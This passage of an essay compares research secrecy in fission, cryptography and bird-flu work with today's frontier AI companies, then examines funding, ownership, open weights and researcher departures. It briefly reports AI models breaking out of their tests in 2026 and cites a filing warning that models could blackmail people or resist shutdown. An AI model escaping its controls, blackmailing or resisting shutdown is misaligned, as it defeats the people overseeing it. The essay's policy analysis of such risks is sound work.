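AI companies have evidence from smaller accidents, which the physicists lacked. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller and more common accidents, if the same reasoning predicts them. Nobody has ever seen a small strangelet accident, but models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests several times in 2026. Before testing Heron, its makers could publish how often they expect it to get past their controls. If they predicted one escape in ten years and had two in three months,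 outsiders would have reason to doubt their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

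## Secrecy in atomic, cryptographic and pathogen research

Physicists could publish the whole safety case for the Large Hadron Collider because nothing in it would help anyone do harm. Scientists working on uranium, cryptography and influenza sometimes had findings that might help someone do harm, and they tried several ways of withholding them.

### Szilard's campaign

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process they called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he had also proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous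 results only among themselves, in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found this proposal alien and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" By mid-March, however, their experiments had shown that each fission releases about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

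Szilard's group proposed that authors submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals not print them. The authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments.

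Joliot's team replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". The French physicists refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with no official standing, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. They needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. A press report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the crucial result. The US government's 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that an American journal had received before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, Joliot had some reason to think that the Americans weren't keeping quiet.

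One refusal ended the scheme, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict, and the Columbia physicists gave up and published. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

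### The graphite measurement and Breit's committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In early 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbed extremely few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep their measurement secret. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had thought secrecy hopeless a year earlier, eventually took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded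 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

This is probably the best evidence from any field that withholding a result can work. Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, because Germany never put resources on the American scale into a bomb and might have failed even with a working reactor. The secrecy also kept Anderson and Fermi's figure from British scientists, who had followed the refugee French team in preferring deuterium and could have used the figure to correct their mistake.

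Szilard could ask for publication delays only from physicists he knew about. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium, though Turner hadn't realised this. In June the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step on that route but hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

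Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired under the National Research Council. (Weart dates this to about June, but according to the Smyth report, Breit proposed the committee in April.) Its members passed papers around by mail, released the harmless ones and limited the rest to a few readers. The government took no part. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, more than a year before the country entered the war.

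Secrecy hurt young physicists most, because they had not yet made their names. Szilard had suggested paying them extra. Breit offered them delayed credit, saying their papers would eventually be published under their original dates. According to APS News (2024), the journal's editor, John Tate, honoured this offer in March 1946 by forwarding 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, including two on element 94 (plutonium).

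In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

When the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942, the scientists no longer decided what to keep secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know they were building a bomb.

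Secrecy created a danger at a uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Staff there did not know that too much of the material in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water made this more likely by slowing the neutrons. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled telling the Army there that Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the material behaved. The Army agreed, and the engineers changed their designs. Like the two teams at Heron's maker, the Oak Ridge staff had lacked information they needed to recognize a danger in their own work.

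Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on regular meetings at which its scientists could discuss the whole problem. These helped the physicists find mistakes and share ideas. Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what he learned, but he would still have known a great deal because he worked on the bomb's central physics.

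### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Two nitrogen nuclei would join, release energy and heat their neighbours, and the reaction might spread around the Earth. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, work on the problem at Los Alamos.

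The surviving calculation, a secret report numbered LA-602, compares how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast hot electrons would lose it as radiation. If the loss is always faster, the fire goes out. Where Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin were unsure of a figure, they chose the more dangerous value. For example, in one version they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided.

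Even then, the losses were larger at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. To reach that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across. This would take over 1,000 tonnes of nuclear material, consumed with perfect efficiency. The first bomb, which the Army tested at the Trinity site in July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

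The three physicists still could not exclude a more complicated way for the air to burn. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, when the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs.

This hazard assessment had clear strengths, since the builders raised the worst possibility themselves, gave it to people who understood it, and made conservative assumptions. A fuller analysis in 1979 confirmed their conclusion. But only project members checked it at the time, and the results didn't reach everyone in the project who needed them. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. In 1959 a magazine reported Compton as saying that he had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster slightly below a limit, which Horgan gives as one in three million and others give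 as three in a million. Bethe replied that the interviewer had misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster.

This confusion lasted for years because the calculation was still secret when the public heard about the fear. The good result doesn't show that secret review is reliable, since Los Alamos scientists also designed the Castle Bravo test and badly underestimated its force.

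### The NSA and the cryptographers

Fission papers could help an enemy, and withholding them in 1940 did not make the public less safe. Research on codes was different because banks and spies could both use the same paper to protect their messages.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Much of the internet's security now depends on this idea. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. It still "regarded the technique as classified", according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes. British government cryptographers had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier but said nothing publicly until 1997, and the main effect of their secrecy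 was that others got the credit.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to a professional society of engineers, giving only his home address, and warned that papers on cryptography at its coming conference might break arms export law. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Martin Hellman, a professor there, that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman presented his students' papers while the students stood on the stage.

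The following spring the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his invention secret or face a fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a May 1978 memorandum in which the Justice Department concluded that the government could not constitutionally use its arms export rules to stop private researchers from publishing. Inman sought a new law but found no political support.

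He then settled for asking. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer proposed a voluntary system in 1981. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes how it worked:

1. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal.
2. The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
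3. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author could still publish, whatever the NSA or the committee recommended.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a problem in only two, which it resolved with the authors. It still worried that a paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through, since the journal and the agency reviewed papers at the same time. Pierce called the system a failure and said researchers had mostly ignored it. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that the NSA said it approved about 93 per cent of submissions, but also describes a case in which the system failed. Xerox had held back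 a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, and said that the NSA had asked it not to publish. A reviewer gave the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites and faced no criminal charges.

Sources disagree about whether the system ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as people found more uses for cryptography. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that it was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that research had apparently suffered no lasting harm. Both could be true if the procedure formally remained in effect after most of the field had outgrown it. At the start, cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. Wallerstein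 doubted that other fields met these conditions, and cryptography itself no longer met them once banks and software companies needed encryption.

The NSA had more success controlling encryption products than research papers. It asked IBM to shorten the key of a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight left 1/256 as many to try. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that this affected Americans too, because the typical computer company made over half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of its products. They judge that export controls worked for 40 of their 50 years. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, after the internet had increased demand for encryption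 and programmers around the world had begun to share code freely.

The benefit to the NSA meant weaker security for everyone else. Inman found that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared. After the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now ask how quickly researchers could get strong encryption into use.

### Asilomar and the bird flu papers

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes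 of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

The scientists at Asilomar restricted experiments but kept nothing secret. Openness made sense when the danger was accidents, since every laboratory gains from knowing what might go wrong. But the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and misuse was the main worry in 2011.

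H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. They hoped to identify mutations that health officials should look for in nature. Fouchier told a conference that the result was "very bad news". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts how the story spread through the media, along with his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

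The two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. People with a legitimate need would still be able to see them. In January influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

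At the end of March the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Since the board's earlier advice, participants at a World Health Organization meeting had called for full publication. The revised papers also made the work look less dangerous, and Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Kawaoka thought the board also understood the benefits better, because he had shown that viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread through the air.

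Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the officials "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The controlled-access level of Navaie's disclosure ladder would also need someone to pass on details in this way.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence. The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year and made them famous. No attacker is known to have used them, but that is weak evidence about whether the board was right to worry.

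### From papers to experiments

The day before the board announced its new advice, the US government introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The government was shifting its attention from finished papers to the planning of experiments, when it could still prevent the hazard.

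In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy, published in May 2024, was to take effect on 6 May 2025 and would have relied on researchers and their institutions to be the first to identify risky projects.

The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. The order ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Trump gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, and they missed the deadline. That left researchers unsure exactly which experiments the government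 wanted to stop.

These rules mainly apply to people who want federal money. Trump's order also called for a plan to cover research done without it. Such research is harder to regulate, and governments face the same problem with privately funded AI companies.

### Comparing the three fields with AI companies

| | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, 1980s | Bird flu, 2011–12 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
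| Number of actors | A few laboratories in several countries | A few dozen researchers at first, then a whole industry | Two teams | A handful of leading companies, with others months behind |
| Ease of copying | A measurement fits in a telegram, but a bomb takes factories | Anyone with a computer can use a published method | A list of mutations is short, but using it takes a skilled laboratory | Weights fit in a file, but running them takes costly chips |
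| Who decides | Physicists, then the Army | The author, on a state agency's advice | The journals, on a state board's advice | The company, unless the government intervenes |
| Experts who see the secret | Breit's committee | NSA staff and an appeals committee | The advisory board | Evaluators invited by the company |

In number of actors, AI looks most like fission research in 1939, when one refusal to withhold results could undo everyone else's restraint. The war changed the physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the committee six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". AI companies have no such common enemy, and they would often need to make a pact with the same competitors they most want to keep secrets from.

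Secrecy lasted longest where knowledge was only a small part of what an imitator needed. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's information and still did not explode a bomb until 1949. AI training methods are similar, since a rival needs a data centre to use them. A finished model's weights are more like encryption software. After Gilmore sent out Merkle's paper, nobody could get it back. A laboratory therefore has good reason to protect its weights much more strictly than its research ideas, which rivals may soon discover for themselves.

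The interests of whoever decides on secrecy also matter. The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 gave up credit for their own discoveries, so others had little reason to doubt their motives. The NSA was a less neutral judge, because public encryption made its eavesdropping harder. An AI company deciding whether its training methods are too dangerous to publish has a similar conflict of interest, because it profits from keeping them secret.

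AI companies could copy the cryptographers' appeals committee fairly easily. Suppose Heron's maker wants to cut a passage from an outside evaluator's report. The company could choose two members of a committee and an independent body could choose the other three. All five would read the full text in confidence. In METR's November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic decided what to remove. The cryptographers could publish even if they lost their appeal, but an evaluator bound by contract could not, so the company would have to agree in advance to accept the committee's decision.

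## How funding and ownership shape the choices

The source of a laboratory's funding does not by itself determine how much it shares. Governments paid for both CERN, whose treaty requires it to publish, and the Manhattan Project, which hid its purpose from most of its own workers. Corporate laboratories have not always kept their research secret either, and AT&T's Bell Labs published widely.

### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

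Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran almost all long-distance telephone service in the United States. Its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, attributes their freedom to the steady income from AT&T's regulated monopoly. He told Marketplace's *Bell Labs the research center behind the transistor and so much more* (2022) that callers once paid $1 for the first minute of a coast-to-coast call, and about three cents of that went to research. Managers could therefore support projects that might not produce useful results for decades. AT&T could also delay introducing Bell Labs' inventions, and Butler (2010), replying to Riordan under the same title, wrote that it often did.

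The monopoly explains why Bell Labs did so much basic research, and an antitrust suit helps explain why other companies got to use it. In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and accused AT&T of refusing to license patents to competitors, among other things. While the case was pending, AT&T's managers were reluctant to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for the transistor. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on it, and 30 companies then bought licences for an advance of $25,000 each. PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999) adds that Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, expected the transistor to improve faster if other laboratories worked on it too.

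The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. AT&T kept Western Electric after intense lobbying by the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research. In return, AT&T had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its 7,820 existing patents to almost anyone free of charge.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on those patents. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so the researchers compared other companies' citations of Bell patents with citations of similar patents. The similar patents came from the same year and technical field and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The two groups stayed level until 1954. Once companies could expect the decree, citations of the Bell patents rose by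 17 per cent over about five years. The rise was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, and only about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open up. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so rivals could use the patents but had few potential customers. In the later journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them, but the close match before 1955 makes it likely that the decree caused most of the difference.

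Telephone customers paid for the research, but an antitrust lawsuit opened it to others. AT&T lost little by freeing patents in industries it could not enter. After its breakup in 1984 it had to compete, and Riordan says research without a return within several years became hard to justify. Communications News' *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* (1983) had already predicted that Bell Labs would share less.

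A decree like the one that removed the legal barrier to using Bell's inventions would do less to open up a frontier AI laboratory. Bell had already disclosed how its inventions worked in its patents. An AI company's most valuable methods are mostly trade secrets, so a court would first have to make the company reveal them.

### The price of not publishing

Employees can also influence how open a company is, because some will accept lower pay to be able to publish. Economists had trouble measuring this trade-off because the best scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Among postdoctoral biologists, offers that allowed more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish, came with lower pay. The pattern held when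 Stern excluded university jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

Scientists differ a lot in how much they care about being allowed to publish. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies with different publication rules. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to see it as a burden, but the more able scientists tended to want more money to give it up. A secretive company can save on salaries by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it may end up with weaker scientists.

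A rich AI company could pay researchers more to accept a ban on publishing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Paying 2,000 researchers an extra $100,000 a year each would take $200 million, or about 0.3 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate. The extra pay would work best on people who publish to advance their careers, and less well on those who believe that science should be open.

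### Who controls the AI companies

The companies differ more in their ownership than in how they treat their best models:

| Company | Who controls it | Main income | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the board | Subscriptions and API sales | Best models without weights, some weaker open-weight models |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold most other votes | Business customers | Models without weights |
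| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | Alphabet's advertising | Gemini without weights, the smaller Gemma models with them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Advertising | Llama with weights, later models partly without |
| Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board | Online shopping and cloud computing | Many open-weight models, but some of its strongest only through an API |
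| DeepSeek | Its founder, who also runs a hedge fund | Hedge fund profits at first, then API sales | Open-weight models |

OpenAI's openness has not followed its legal form. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and left the training methods out of the GPT-4 report while a non-profit controlled it. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It restructured later, in October, into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its non-profit foundation kept control of the board and took about a 26 per cent stake, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

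Anthropic's investors get few of the votes. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the buyers have no vote on those directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other questions. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

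The trust may be weaker than this sounds. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule it together, and it looks better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. Anthropic recently announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined as a trustee, an appointment that fits that description.

A business partner can also influence a laboratory without holding votes. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's observation that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on customers that also compete with it. As suppliers, these companies could raise their prices or give their own models priority.

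### Why a company gives its weights away

Meta first let anyone download Llama's weights in July 2023, and Zuckerberg explained the business reasons in an open letter a year later. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not reduce its main income. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, the way Meta depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. By 2024, people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times, according to Björkegren. Outside developers who adapt a model or make it cheaper to run also do free work for the company that released it.

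Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. By then Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta was spending heavily to recruit a new research team. Meta released that team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta's controlling shareholder and main source of income stayed the same throughout. The company may have worried more about misuse as its models improved, or wanted to keep an expensive new model for itself.

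A company loses least by releasing its model's weights when it is behind its competitors. Björkegren cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than equally capable closed ones. A company with the fifth-best model could hardly charge high prices for closed access anyway, so it gives up little income by releasing the weights. It also gains users and makes it harder for the leader to keep its prices high.

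Other companies that release their weights can recover the cost by selling something that goes with the model. Alibaba, for example, rents out computers on which customers can run its models. Open weights may also help Chinese developers win foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China, since those customers can run the model on their own machines. A developer that is short of chips also benefits, because its users supply the computing power. Anthropic has no comparable business, so releasing its weights would mean giving away its main product.

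If this account is right, we would expect a company to open its weaker models and keep its strongest ones closed. Google does this with Gemma and Gemini, and OpenAI with gpt-oss and its main GPT models. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models but offers its larger Qwen Max models only through an API. Björkegren found that open-weight models were generally further from the frontier when they were released. A developer that caught up with the leaders would have more to lose by continuing to open everything.

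### What a stock market listing reveals

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Because of this duty, Anthropic has disclosed information that was not in its voluntary reports. For example, Rijo found $895.4 billion of compute commitments in the company's amended filing from early November. That is well above the $630 billion of infrastructure contracts reported in October, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

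The filings also describe dangers in stronger language than companies normally use about their products. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other passages warn that models could blackmail people or resist shutdown, according to the article from The Register that Tsai quotes. Anthropic also stated in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

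However, the law is mainly concerned with what might hurt investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A long list of possible disasters also helps protect a company from lawsuits, so its lawyers have a reason to mention every danger, such as a model resisting shutdown, without saying how likely it is or how often it happened in tests. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible.

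Shareholders also gain from secrecy, since a better training method gives the company an advantage only while competitors don't have it. Anthropic's directors have some legal freedom to publish anyway. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The directors could cite this duty to defend publishing a safety method that cost the company sales, but it doesn't oblige them to publish.

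How much a listing reveals also depends on what else the company does. Anthropic's accounts are almost entirely about AI. Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, but investors mostly see their AI spending combined with the costs of much larger businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that xAI belongs to SpaceX. Its figures could be just as hard to separate from those for rockets and satellites.

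### The researchers leaving DeepMind

Stern's finding implies that a laboratory restricting publication should have to pay more or lose staff. Google DeepMind seems a good test case because it reportedly embargoes some papers for six months. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

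Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that DeepMind's decline had coincided with its tighter publication rules, but a lot else was happening at the same time. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that current and former staff described large cash offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly expected to build products for Google. Nolan also describes 60-hour weeks and anger over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, said that the contract triggered his resignation.

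Most of the people who left DeepMind don't seem to have been looking for somewhere more open. In the year before August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, all of which keep important methods secret. The publication rules could still have contributed to the departures. If DeepMind no longer offered unusual freedom, its researchers had less reason to turn down better pay elsewhere.

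The ratio can also mislead because it depends on hiring and on the size of the staff. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers that hired 600 in a year and lost 5 per cent, or 50, would have a ratio of 12. If it grew to 3,000 researchers, again lost 5 per cent, or 150, and hired only 300, the ratio would fall to 2, even though researchers were no more likely to leave.

Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, which may omit some staff. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2 per cent of recent leavers and 15.6 per cent of new arrivals, as one might expect if the embargo encouraged people to leave. But rivals also want those specialists most, which could explain the difference. The AlphaFold2 team had published its work, yet 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have left. A better test would compare teams covered by the embargo with other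 teams at DeepMind, before and after the rules changed.

### Ownership against the other explanations

Google is more open with Gemma than with Gemini, and Meta changed its approach to openness under the same controlling shareholder, so ownership presumably does not decide how open a laboratory is. Competition explains both cases better. It also explains why Anthropic, despite its trust and public purpose, removed commercially useful evidence from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

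Fear of misuse better explains why Anthropic turned away customers for Mythos Preview. But the industry has no common limit on releasing models that could be misused. Chinese developers have released the weights of increasingly capable models, while American companies have often kept comparable ones behind an API. If all companies applied the same safety standard, they would make the same choice for models with similar capabilities.

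Governments can push laboratories toward either openness or secrecy. The American government opened Bell's patents through a lawsuit, but in 2026 it restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In China, official support for open models and the commercial interests of companies that are behind would both lead to open weights, so the releases alone don't show which explanation is right. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, which suggests that commercial interests matter even there.

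Companies under the same government can also respond differently. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements that let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. This dispute was about how customers may use a model rather than what a company publishes, but it suggests that the people in control can matter when they are willing to lose business. Anthropic's founders will keep much of that control after the listing, but their decisions will then put public investors' savings at risk as well as their own.

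A clearer test would come if a Chinese developer took the lead. If it then stopped releasing its best weights, the most likely reason would be competition, though it might also have become more worried about misuse. If it kept releasing them, government policy or income from another business would be a more likely explanation.
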